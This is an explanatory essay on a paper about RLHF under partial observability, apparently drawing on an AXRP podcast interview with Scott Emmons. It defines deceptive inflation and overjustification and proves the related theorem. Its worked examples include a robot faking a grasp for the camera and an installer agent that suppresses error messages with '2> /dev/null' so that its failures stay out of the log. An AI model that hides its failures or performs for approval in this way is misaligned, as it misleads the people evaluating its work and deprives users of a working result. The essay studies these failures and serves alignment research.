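In an interview with Filan on episode *33* of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave examples from his childhood. His parents had told him to clean the house, and he wanted to go out and play. Sweeping dirt under the couch would raise their overestimation error. Carrying the broom through the living room, so they could see him working, would lower their underestimation error. The other two cases would be a child who pointed out the dirt under the couch, which would lower the overestimation error, and a child who cleaned a room that nobody checked instead of one in plain view, which would raise the underestimation error.

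RLHF therefore encourages one misleading behaviour, raising E+, and one informing behaviour, lowering E−. Lang and colleagues call the harmful forms of these deceptive inflation and overjustification. Emmons hoped the incentive to inform might offset the incentive to deceive, but it applies only to information that makes the policy look better. A policy that reveals a failure the evaluator would have missed lowers its own apparent value, so training discourages the disclosure that an evaluator may need most.

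As with the robot, misleading someone in this sense doesn't require intent. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately made no claims about a system's internal reasoning.

Emmons also thought the incentives would arise in any process that maximises people's estimate of how good the outcome is. The identity supports this, since its derivation doesn't involve RLHF. A company that picked the best-rated of several finished systems would favour the same two behaviours.

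### An evaluator who knew the policy

In the model, the evaluator's belief depends on what they see and not on which policy produced it. Suppose they knew the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly. They would value the image at 0 if they knew that the robot only ever held its hand in front of the object, and at 10 if they knew that it always made a real attempt. The apparent value would equal the true value in both cases, and Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Even an evaluator who saw nothing would get the value right, because they could calculate the policy's expected return without watching it.

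Such an evaluator could still misjudge individual trajectories. Suppose a policy grasps the object 60% of the time and otherwise ends up with its hand in front of it. The evaluator sees the same image either way and values it at 6. It underestimates each success by 4 and overestimates each failure by 6, so E− is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and E+ is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. These errors cancel in the apparent value, which is a good reason to track both and not just the net difference.

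Lang and colleagues call this kind of evaluator unrealistic. A weaker and more plausible condition is that the evaluator's belief is right on average over all the policies they might be watching, but this isn't enough. If 70% of such images across many robots show real grasps, the evaluator's belief is right on average, yet they would still credit a robot that always fakes the grasp with 7. Emmons told Filan that people can reason perfectly from the evidence they have and still lack the evidence to judge how good the outcome is.

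The evaluator's belief also affects which policy training produces. Of the three policies in the first table, the fake grasp has the highest apparent value if the evaluator thinks the image is more than 48% likely to be real. Below 48%, the policy that spends time showing the object has the highest apparent value. Training doesn't produce the policy with the highest true value in either case. Emmons said that an evaluator could in principle choose how to form beliefs so that training produces better behaviour, but the paper doesn't develop this into a method.

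### How much the other assumptions matter

Assuming that people choose Boltzmann-rationally makes learning easier for RLHF, because people who follow the rule exactly reveal how much they prefer one outcome to another as well as which they prefer. Real people don't choose this way, and Filan found it odd to infer exact strengths of preference from how often people make mistakes. But a result about how learning fails is stronger if it holds even under an assumption that makes learning easier. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

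They don't prove this for every realistic evaluator, but they do show that changing the choice rule doesn't always solve the problem. Their example also applies to the robot. Suppose it can try to grasp the object, hold its hand in front of it, or miss on purpose. If the evaluator's choices favour the image of an apparent grasp over that of a visible miss, holding the hand in front does best, because it always looks like a grasp, while a real attempt sometimes fails. If the choices favour the visible miss, missing on purpose does best. No preference between the two images makes a real attempt do better than both alternatives.

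The model also assumes that the evaluator averages over every trajectory that could explain what they saw. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that in a complex environment, people form beliefs about only a few features of what happened. The model also has a single evaluator whose goals never change, so it doesn't cover people who disagree about what is good or who come to want something else. It can still cover approval that people later regret, provided that the trajectory continues to the eventual outcome and the evaluator rates it before seeing that outcome.

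Limited time or expertise might also count as partial observability. A user who can't read code learns little from seeing a program. Emmons compared this to playing chess against a computer that can examine ten times as many positions. The human sees the whole board but doesn't know the value of the positions they had no time to work out. This idea helped motivate the research, but Emmons acknowledged that the paper contains nothing precise about it.

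The identity would carry over, since it holds for any belief, including a mistaken one about something in plain view. But it is unproven that people who lack time or knowledge judge by averaging over possible explanations. They might instead go by an answer's length or confident tone. A second camera would show people what they couldn't see before, but it wouldn't help them understand it.

For language models, the most serious omission from Lang and colleagues' model is what the system tells people. They assume that observations depend only on the environment's state and not directly on the policy's actions. This leaves out systems that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages your savings and tells you they are growing when they aren't. One could treat the report as part of the state, but the evaluator's belief would then have to include how far they trust it. An evaluator who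 learned to trust an early version of the system could be wrong to trust a later one, because training on their approval also changes what the system reports.

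## Choosing what to compare the policy with, and the case for the optimal policy

Lang and colleagues compared the evaluator's errors about the trained policy with the evaluator's errors about the policy with the highest true value. This is inconvenient because nobody knows that policy for most real tasks, but the more convenient baselines have serious faults.

### Why zero error is the wrong standard

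An example in the appendix to Lang and colleagues' paper shows why we can't simply require a good policy to cause no overestimation. An agent can aim for one of four outcomes, a, b, c or d. The evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d, and thinks the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. The returns in the table are illustrative.

| Returns of a, b, c and d | RLHF selects | True return | Apparent return | Best choice |
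|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −20, 6, 4 | c | 6 | 5 | a |
| 10, −20, 6, 12 | c | 6 | 9 | d |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | b | 6 | 8 | b |

In the top row, the evaluator values a and b at −5, the average of 10 and −20, and values c and d at 5. An agent that aims for d ends up at b once in a hundred attempts, so c is the safest way to look good, and RLHF selects it. The evaluator doesn't overestimate c, but the agent gets a return of 6 instead of 10 because a looks the same as the disastrous b.

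The middle row differs only in the return of d, which is now 12. RLHF still selects c for the same reason, and c is still worth 6, but the evaluator now overestimates it by 3. Lang and colleagues conclude that training doesn't optimise the error itself.

In the bottom row, an agent that aims for a ends up at d half the time, for an average return of 5. Aiming for b gives a reliable 6, the best it can do. The evaluator values b at 8 because the outcome might have been a. A developer who insisted on zero overestimation would reject the best policy in the bottom row and accept the poor one in the top row.

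### Doing nothing, and telling people everything

A developer could instead compare the trained policy with one that does nothing. If the evaluator can see that the agent is idle, they make no errors about it, so the developer would again be requiring zero error, and the best policy in the bottom row would still look suspect.

A policy that tells people as much as possible is at the other extreme. Emmons told Filan that the researchers had tested their definitions on thought experiments that never reached the paper, including one about a phone book. Suppose someone asks you for the name on page 79. You don't know it, but you would have known it if an AI system had read you the phone book instead of doing nothing. A comparison with the most informative policy would imply that the idle system deceived you, which would be a strange thing to say. The example also counts against using the idle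 policy as the baseline, because a system that withheld everything it had learned would leave you no worse informed than an idle one.

Counting only errors about the return removes part of the problem, since hardly anyone cares about page 79. But a policy could also spend all its time reporting on things people do care about, which would give them very accurate beliefs but get very little work done.

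The optimal policy stops to inform people only when the information is worth stopping for. Comparing the trained policy with it means asking what the evaluator would have believed if the agent had done the task well. That seems the right question if the worry is that training has sacrificed the task for approval. As Emmons described it, the reference provides a counterfactual, so that one can say the trained policy caused the extra error, and a normal level of error to measure from.

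### The two definitions

Write π for the policy under examination and π_ref for the reference policy. As before, E+ and E− are the average overestimation and underestimation errors, J is the true value and J_obs the apparent value. The policy π exhibits deceptive inflation relative to π_ref if

- E+(π) > E+(π_ref), and
- J_obs(π) ≥ J_obs(π_ref).

It exhibits overjustification relative to π_ref if

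- E−(π) < E−(π_ref), and
- J(π) < J(π_ref).

Lang and colleagues' examples of deceptive inflation are an agent that steals money out of sight and then deposits it in plain view, and an agent that turns a camera away. An overjustifying agent might choose a less effective action because people can see it better, or take up their time with information they didn't much want. The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where it describes an external reward weakening someone's own motivation to do a task.

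Correcting someone's low opinion of your work isn't a fault in itself, so overjustification also requires a loss of true value. Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, where someone accepts a loss to prove a quality they really have. Emmons agreed that the ideas are similar but pointed out that in economics the signaller bears the loss, whereas here the human bears it and the agent gets a higher score.

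Deceptive inflation is a mathematical version of the definition in Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), where *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". Lang and colleagues measure false belief by the evaluator's error, and treat the error as systematic if its average over the policy's trajectories exceeds the average under the reference policy. The outcome the policy pursues is a high apparent value. One could substitute other objectives and other errors, such as the evaluator not knowing that the agent entered a forbidden state. Lang and colleagues think the word "deception" fits best when training selected the policy for the objective in question.

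A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its formal definition of deception from signalling theory in the study of animals. Under this definition, a system deceives when it induces false beliefs to get an outcome that benefits it. For a policy trained by RLHF, the obvious benefit would be a high score.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.5 in Lang and colleagues' paper connects these definitions to training. It assumes that

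- a given state always looks the same to the evaluator,
- the trained policy, π_obs, is one that standard RLHF would select with unlimited comparisons, so no policy has a higher apparent value, and
- some other policy has a higher true value than π_obs.

Let π* be an optimal policy. Then, relative to π*, the trained policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof needs only the identity J_obs = J + E+ − E−, which we can rearrange as J_obs − J = E+ − E−. Since no policy looks better than π_obs,

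J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*) ≥ 0.

Since π* has the highest true value and π_obs doesn't,

J(π*) − J(π_obs) > 0.

Adding these inequalities and grouping the terms by policy gives

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] > 0.

By the identity, each bracket equals E+ − E− for that policy. Substituting and regrouping gives

[E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π_obs)] > 0.

Since the sum is positive, overestimation must have risen, underestimation must have fallen, or both. If overestimation has risen, the trained policy exhibits deceptive inflation, because it also looks at least as good as π*. If underestimation has fallen, it exhibits overjustification, because it is also actually worse than π*.

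By the same algebra, the rise in E+ plus the fall in E− equals the gain in apparent value plus the loss in true value. The evaluator's errors therefore shift in the trained policy's favour by at least the loss in true value.

Compared with the robot that really tried to grasp the object, the earlier robot that held its hand in front of it has an apparent value 2.8 higher (7 instead of 4.2) and a true value 6 lower (0 instead of 6). These differences add up to 8.8. Its overestimation is 7 higher and its underestimation is 1.8 lower, which also adds up to 8.8.

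By the definitions, the faking robot exhibits both failures. "Overjustification" describes its behaviour poorly, because the robot hasn't informed anyone of anything. Underestimation fell only because there are no longer any real grasps for the evaluator to undervalue. The labels describe changes in average error, so a developer would still have to look at the behaviour to learn what caused those changes. Because the errors are averaged, the trained policy may also produce some misleading trajectories less often than the optimal policy does, even when the labels apply.

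Deceptive inflation requires an apparent value at least as high as the reference policy's, so a tie meets this condition. Emmons described the condition to Filan as an increase, which would exclude ties. Suppose an optimal policy has a true and apparent value of 7, while the trained policy has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 7. Overestimation has risen by 7, and there was no underestimation to reduce. If the definition required a strictly higher apparent value, the trained policy would exhibit neither failure. The theorem would then need the further condition that π* looks worse than π_obs and no policy looks better than π_obs.

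### Which other reference policies would work

The proof uses the optimality of the two policies only to establish that the trained policy looks at least as good as the reference and is truly worse. The reference can therefore be any policy, optimal or not, that is truly better than the trained one and looks no better. Lang and colleagues state this more general result as a lemma.

The reference policy can't be arbitrary. Emmons believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary one, and Filan suggested that listeners find a small counterexample as an exercise. The robot example provides one. Suppose the reference robot also holds its hand in front of the object, but crushes the object behind it, for a true return of −5. The evaluator doesn't consider that the object might be crushed and still values the image at 7, so the overestimation error is 12. The trained robot only fakes the grasp,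 and its overestimation error is 7. It has a lower overestimation error and a higher true value than the crushing robot, so it exhibits neither failure even though it is useless.

The comparison can also mislead when the reference policy looks better than the trained one. Under the theorem's assumptions no such reference policy exists, but real training rarely finds the policy with the highest possible apparent value. For example, a robot that visibly misses the object every time has true and apparent values of 0, and the evaluator makes no errors about it. Compared with the robot that tries to grasp, it has less underestimation and a lower true value, so it meets the definition of overjustification even though it is merely incompetent. A developer should therefore check that the trained policy looks at least as good as the reference before interpreting the label.

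Emmons told Filan that the researchers had considered publishing a general template in which readers could use any reference policy. They decided against it because changing the reference could alter the definition's meaning so much that people might easily choose the wrong one. The paper's definitions still contain an unspecified π_ref, but the theorem sets it to the optimal policy. The crushing robot example suggests that the researchers' caution was justified. If any reference were allowed, a developer who wanted to clear a policy could compare it with one that deceives people more. Emmons did think that other references could also be sensible.

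### When the best policy misleads people

Filan noticed that the optimal policy might itself cause overestimation. A trained policy could then give people false beliefs without exhibiting deceptive inflation, as long as it did so less than the optimal policy would. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the evaluator overestimates the best policy by 2, so only errors above 2 would count as deceptive inflation.

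The theorem limits how much the comparison can miss this way. Suppose the optimal policy has a true value of 10, an overestimation error of 3 and an underestimation error of 4, so it looks worth 9. A trained policy with a true value of 7, an overestimation error of 2 and no underestimation error also looks worth 9. Its overestimation error is smaller than the optimal policy's, so it doesn't exhibit deceptive inflation, but it does exhibit overjustification. The comparison may give such a policy an odd label, but it will always find at least one of the two failures. By contrast, a trained policy that is as good as the optimal one may mislead people just as much without exhibiting either failure.

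If people object to being misled, the reward function can also include a penalty for it. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent earns less reward for a failure it hides than for the same failure left visible. Because the reward then favours openness, comparing the trained policy with the optimal policy becomes a stricter test.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether the best policy for an assistant that shared a person's goals exactly would ever involve keeping information from that person. In their model, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what determines it, and either may see things that the other doesn't. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward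 while giving them more information. One observation gives more information than another if deleting or blurring parts of the first could produce the second, but not the other way round.

In many cases, the best assistant is open with the person. Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The person can then do nothing and get 0, or run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only after a successful installation and gain 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on the log, even though this exposes its failures. More generally, if the person sees everything the assistant sees, there is always an optimal solution without interference.

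An assistant that knows more than the person may have to interfere. Suppose a person is choosing a version of a program to install from a list of up to ten. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the person's other software, and its only possible action is to remove versions from the list. It does best by removing the incompatible ones, so that the person can choose well without knowing why the list is short. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this one, every optimal solution involves this kind of interference. In their simulations of a person choosing between products, the incentive to interfere grew with the amount of information that only the assistant had.

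A person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy rather than by its separate actions, some optimal solution always avoids it. They also show that someone who knows the policy can keep their beliefs calibrated, so that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time, which is why they use the word "interference" rather than "deception". This reassurance doesn't apply to Lang and colleagues' evaluator, who doesn't know which policy they are watching.

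It also doesn't apply to people who don't respond optimally. Suppose an assistant will later choose computers for a user and needs to learn whether they prefer machines built for graphics processors. Only machines with ordinary processors are available today. If the assistant labels one as a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from the user's choice. A user who prefers graphics processors will pick the mislabelled machine and overestimate what they are getting. The assistant could ask instead, but Emmons and colleagues are considering cases with so many decisions that asking every time would be a burden.

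An assistant may also do better by simplifying. In another of their examples, a user must choose between two settings for a command. One setting is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which. The user chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1, so they make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. After reading the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4 and choose it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, they choose it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The best assistant therefore shows them the summary.

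Under Lang and colleagues' definitions, the assistant that shows the manual surprisingly exhibits overjustification relative to the optimal assistant. A user who has read the summary values the better setting at 4 when it is really worth 1 or 7, so the overestimation and underestimation errors are each about 1.5. With the manual, both errors are 0, but the true value is 0.07 lower. The label is technically correct, since showing the manual does slightly more harm than good, but few developers would want a warning about it. Checking the apparent value helps here too, because the manual policy looks slightly worse than the optimal one, so training on approval would not have favoured it.

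The theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't limit the reference policy's own errors. But a developer can't treat the optimal policy as a model of openness. The optimal policy also depends on how the system and the person can communicate. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with free and unlimited messaging has no need to remove things from a list, although they warn that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them. If a system can explain what it has left out, there will be less reason for its optimal policy to hide things, and the baseline will be more demanding.

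### When the best policy teaches too well

Filan also raised the opposite worry, that the optimal policy might teach people a great deal as a by-product of doing the task, including things that are hard to explain. A trained policy might then count as deceptive just because it taught them less.

Suppose the best possible coding assistant always explains which cases its tests leave out. The trained assistant writes equally good code but explains nothing, so users think the code is more reliable than it is. Its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than the optimal assistant's, so it exhibits deceptive inflation. Emmons answered that one could choose a different reference policy that helps people but hasn't learned to teach them in such a sophisticated way.

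The objection applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. A policy that informs people less than the optimal one exhibits deceptive inflation only if it also looks at least as good. If users would have acted on the missing explanation, leaving it out made them worse off, and the label seems fair. If they would have ignored it, the trained assistant is as good as the optimal one and the developer has little to fix.

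### More than one optimal policy

Several policies can have the same highest true value but leave people with different beliefs. The theorem holds for each of them, but the result of the comparison may depend on which one is used as the baseline.

| | True value, J | E+ | E− | Apparent value, J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimal policy A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimal policy B | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

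The trained policy exhibits deceptive inflation but not overjustification relative to policy A, and the reverse relative to policy B. The loss of true value is 2 either way, so the choice of baseline affects only the diagnosis, but a developer may choose a remedy based on that diagnosis.

Policy A seems the better reference because the agent could have followed it and done the task equally well without misleading anyone. The trained policy's 2 points of overestimation were therefore avoidable. Comparing it with policy B would make this error look acceptable only because another good policy misleads people more. A developer who knew of several optimal policies could use the one with the smallest errors, or at least report when the verdict depends on which one is used.

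### The evaluator's beliefs and the policy's intentions

Whether a policy counts as deceptive also depends on the evaluator. Emmons gave the example of a robot that only opens a refrigerator, and an evaluator who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot may then count as deceptive.

The definition should use the beliefs of the actual evaluators, because training responds to their approval. Filan asked whether it should use those of an ideal reasoner instead. For an ideal reasoner who also knew the policy, apparent value would always equal true value, so the comparison would never find a policy that looked better than another while being worse, however badly real people were misled.

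Emmons replied that the definition makes most sense for a policy produced by optimisation. If opening the refrigerator raises the robot's ratings, RLHF may well come to select it through trial and error, but there is no such pressure if it doesn't affect the ratings. A developer should therefore also ask how the policy arose, because an untrained robot might satisfy the definition by coincidence.

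Other researchers make intention part of the definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses an account that Ward and colleagues developed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. On this account, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

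Beliefs and intentions are defined here by behaviour, so identifying them doesn't require looking inside the system. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intended an outcome if it would have been willing to switch to some alternative policy had the outcome been guaranteed to happen anyway.

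In one of their games, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gains 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and it also gains 1, whether or not it is attacked, if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak defender gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent wrongly treats it as strong. If the opponent were never going to attack, the weak defender would retreat and gain 3. It therefore defends to prevent an attack, which is deception under the definition.

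This account handles the refrigerator case easily. A robot that wanted only to get the door open would have opened it whatever the evaluator thought, so it didn't intend to win their approval. The robot that fakes a grasp is a harder case. It plausibly meets the test for intention, because it would have no reason to prefer faking to an honest attempt if it received approval whatever it did. But its evaluator values the image at 7 and would value a clearly visible grasp at 10. The evaluator isn't acting as though they had observed a real grasp, so it isn't clear that they hold a false belief in the required sense. Lang and colleagues define errors that vary in degree, so their definitions can cover an evaluator who is only partly convinced.

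It seems right to leave the system's intention out when detecting over-optimisation. A developer wants to know whether training has sacrificed true value for approval, and that loss is the same whether or not the system meant to mislead anyone. Intention matters more when deciding whether to trust the system in other situations, where it might find new ways to mislead people.

Including intention wouldn't remove the need for a reference policy either. The defender counts as intending to prevent an attack only in comparison with an honest alternative, and Sahbane and colleagues' test for deception requires a reference policy. When they used the test during training, they started with a known safe policy as the reference and replaced it whenever they found a better one that passed. This produced the best honest policy in both of their games. However, the games were small enough to check every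 possible situation, and the researchers acknowledge that the method needs a safe policy to start from.

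## A worked comparison: an agent that installs software and hides its errors

The comparison with an optimal policy is easier to judge in a case small enough to calculate in full. Lang and colleagues give two such cases, in which an AI agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only the log. The logs have only a few lines, so the cause of each failure is easy to find, but they expect the same problem in real systems whose logs run to thousands of lines.

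### The task and the log

In Example A, the agent can install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets other programs compute on the card. Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1. After that, installing CUDA succeeds with probability p. A success adds 10, and a failure subtracts 5, perhaps because it breaks something else on the computer. Installing CUDA before the drivers always fails.

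The agent can also add `2> /dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards error messages. The log then shows successes but not failures. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts 5 + r instead of 5. The extra penalty r might represent the time someone later spends looking for the fault.

Suppose the log reports that the drivers installed correctly and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to the hidden failure, which we can call their suspicion. They value this silent log at

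(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A completely empty log is ambiguous in the same way, since the agent may have done nothing or may have tried CUDA first and hidden the failure. To keep the algebra short, Lang and colleagues assume the evaluator is equally suspicious in both cases. The evaluator values every other log correctly. When an installation succeeds, they can't tell whether the agent would have hidden any errors, but the return is 11 either way.

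### An even chance of success

With p = 0.5, h = 0.5 and r = 1, the evaluator values the silent log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. If the agent installs the drivers and tries CUDA with errors hidden, half of its attempts succeed and return 11. The other half fail and return −5, but the evaluator values them at −2. This policy's true value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3, and its apparent value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. The evaluator overestimates each failure by 3, which averages 1.5 over all attempts.

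The same calculation for all six policies gives

| Policy | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries CUDA first, hides errors | −6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA first, logs errors | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs drivers, then stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs drivers, tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Installs drivers, tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

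The optimal policy is the last one, which logs its errors. RLHF selects the one above it, which hides them, because its apparent value is higher (4.5 instead of 3.5). This policy exhibits deceptive inflation, because both its apparent value and its overestimation (1.5 instead of 0) are higher than the optimal policy's. It doesn't exhibit overjustification, because the evaluator underestimates neither policy.

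The user loses only half a point from this, but the evaluator thinks the user has gained a whole point. Together, these make up the 1.5 points of overestimation.

### How much suspicion prevents hiding

The error-hiding policy and the optimal one differ only when CUDA fails. A failure in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator knows it. A hidden failure looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better if

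1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5/(5 + r).

The chance of success p drops out, because both policies fail equally often. With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures. The threshold is this high because an error message makes the evaluator certain of the failure, whereas a silent log leaves some chance that the agent merely stopped after installing the drivers, which would have been fine.

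The threshold falls as the penalty rises, from 0.5 for r = 5 to 0.1 for r = 45. For r = 0, hiding looks better at any suspicion short of certainty, but both policies are optimal because the user doesn't mind hidden errors.

A trusting evaluator can lose much more than half a point. The expected loss from hiding is (1 − p)r, since the loss occurs only when the installation fails. Suppose the evaluator's suspicion is 0.1 and the penalty r is 40. The suspicion is then below the threshold of 5/45, or about 0.11, so RLHF still selects the error-hiding agent. At p = 0.5, the user loses 20 points on average.

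The trained agent never stops after the drivers, so every silent log it produces hides a failure, and the correct suspicion for this agent is 1. An evaluator who learned this from experience and retrained the agent would get one that logs its errors. Filan pointed out to Emmons that the evaluator's beliefs should match the agent that those beliefs produce, and that such beliefs may be hard to find. In this example they are easy to find, because any suspicion above 5/6 produces an agent that logs its errors, and that agent never produces a silent log that could prove the suspicion wrong.

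### A baseline that clears the agent

Now suppose the developer compares the error-hiding agent with the policy that tries CUDA first and hides the errors. This reference always fails, and the evaluator overestimates it by 3. The evaluator overestimates the error-hiding agent by only 1.5, so the agent no longer exhibits deceptive inflation. Underestimation is 0 for both, so the agent doesn't exhibit overjustification either. It still hides every failure, but it receives neither label because the reference hides twice as many.

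The policy that does nothing would have been a much better baseline. Its overestimation is 0 and its apparent value is −3, so the error-hiding agent again exhibits deceptive inflation relative to it. The result is the same if the baseline is the agent that stops after the drivers or the one that tries CUDA first and logs the error. A reference policy can therefore be far from optimal and still lead to the right classification.

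The developer can't tell from the feedback alone which baseline would reveal the error-hiding agent and which would miss it. Doing nothing and hiding a doomed installation both produce an empty log, so the evaluator gives both an apparent value of −3.

### When the installation will probably fail

If the agent logs its errors, trying CUDA adds 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 on average, so it is worth trying only if p is above 1/3. Suppose the chance of success p is 0.1, the evaluator is very suspicious, with h = 0.9, and the penalty r is still 1. The agent should now install the drivers and stop, but this leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4.

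| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The three policies that skip the drivers do worse on both measures than at least one of these, so we can ignore them. RLHF selects the agent that tries CUDA and logs its errors. Nine times out of ten it visibly fails, for a return of −4. This still looks better than the −4.4 of a silent log, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

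This is overjustification because, relative to the policy that stops, underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0 and true value falls from 1 to −2.5. There is no overestimation, so the agent doesn't exhibit deceptive inflation.

Filan told Emmons that he rather liked the idea of a robot that makes an effort to keep him informed, and asked how much he should worry about overjustification. Emmons saw it more as a trade-off between two things people want than as a new danger, and agreed that one could see it as a tax on being cautious. In this example the tax is 3.5 points, and in return the user gets only an honest report of a failure that wouldn't have happened if the agent had stopped.

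### Why no level of suspicion works

The obvious remedy is a less suspicious evaluator. The table shows the apparent value of the same three policies at different levels of suspicion.

| Suspicion, h | Stops | Hides errors | Logs errors | RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.5 | Hides errors |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −2.5 | Hides errors |
| 0.9 | −4.4 | −2.86 | −2.5 | Logs errors |
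| 1 | −5.0 | −3.4 | −2.5 | Logs errors |

RLHF never selects the agent that stops. Subtracting its apparent value from that of the error-hiding agent gives

p(10 + h(5 + r)),

which is positive for any suspicion as long as success is possible at all. If the hidden attempt fails, it leaves exactly the same log as stopping. If it succeeds, it leaves a much better one. However the evaluator feels about silent logs, they will dislike the agent that always produces them at least as much as the one that only sometimes does. So whenever p is above 0 but below 1/3, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy.

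The evaluator can only choose which wrong policy they get. High suspicion is the better choice here, because the agent that logs its errors has a true value of −2.5, compared with −3.4 for the one that hides them. At a suspicion of 0.5, the error-hiding agent also shows both failures relative to the optimal policy. Its overestimation is 2.7 instead of 0, and its underestimation is 0 instead of 3.

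Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent always stopped after installing the drivers, no silent log would hide an error, so the evaluator's correct suspicion would be 0. But at a suspicion of 0, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, even though the agent that stops after the drivers is the best one.

### Paying to be seen, or doing nothing and getting the credit

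In Example B, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation writes to the log only if it fails, so the absence of a message can mean that it succeeded. A `--verbose` option makes it report successes too, but the user would rather not read such long output.

Every policy we need to consider installs Python, so we can leave out Python's value. A quiet success with NumPy is worth 5, a verbose success is worth 5 − r, and a failure is worth −1. If only Python appears in the log, NumPy could have installed quietly or the agent could have never tried to install it. Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to the quiet success. They value this log at 5t.

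Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1. The best policy is then to install NumPy with the default settings. The table gives the results for a trusting evaluator (t = 0.9) and a doubtful one (t = 0.1).

| After installing Python, the agent | True value, J | J_obs, E+ and E− at t = 0.9 | J_obs, E+ and E− at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5, 4.5 and 0 | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 |
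| Tries NumPy, default log | 2 | 1.75, 0 and 0.25 | −0.25, 0 and 2.25 |
| Tries NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5, 0 and 0 | 1.5, 0 and 0 |

With the doubtful evaluator, RLHF selects verbose logging. The agent gives up half a point of true value to prove that it did the work, as the term "overjustification" suggests. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

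With the trusting evaluator, RLHF selects the agent that skips NumPy. The evaluator will probably assume that it installed NumPy quietly, so trying would only risk a visible failure. Skipping looks better than verbose logging if 5t is greater than 5p − rp − (1 − p), or

t > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

For p = 0.5 and r = 1, this threshold is 0.3, where the agent switches from verbose logging to skipping. It never uses the default log, whatever the level of trust. With the default log, a successful installation looks exactly like skipping and a failed one looks worse, so skipping looks better than trying unless the installation is certain to succeed.

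### Overjustification without any information

When t = 0.9, the agent that skips NumPy exhibits deceptive inflation, because its overestimation is 4.5, compared with 0 for the optimal policy, and it looks better than that policy. It also exhibits overjustification, because underestimation falls from 0.25 to 0 and true value from 2 to 0. As with the robot that faked a grasp, underestimation falls only because there are no successes to undervalue.

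The verbose agent eliminates the same error by letting the evaluator see each success, but the definition doesn't distinguish between the two agents. A developer who took the label literally might ask the agent to report less, which wouldn't help if the agent already reports nothing.

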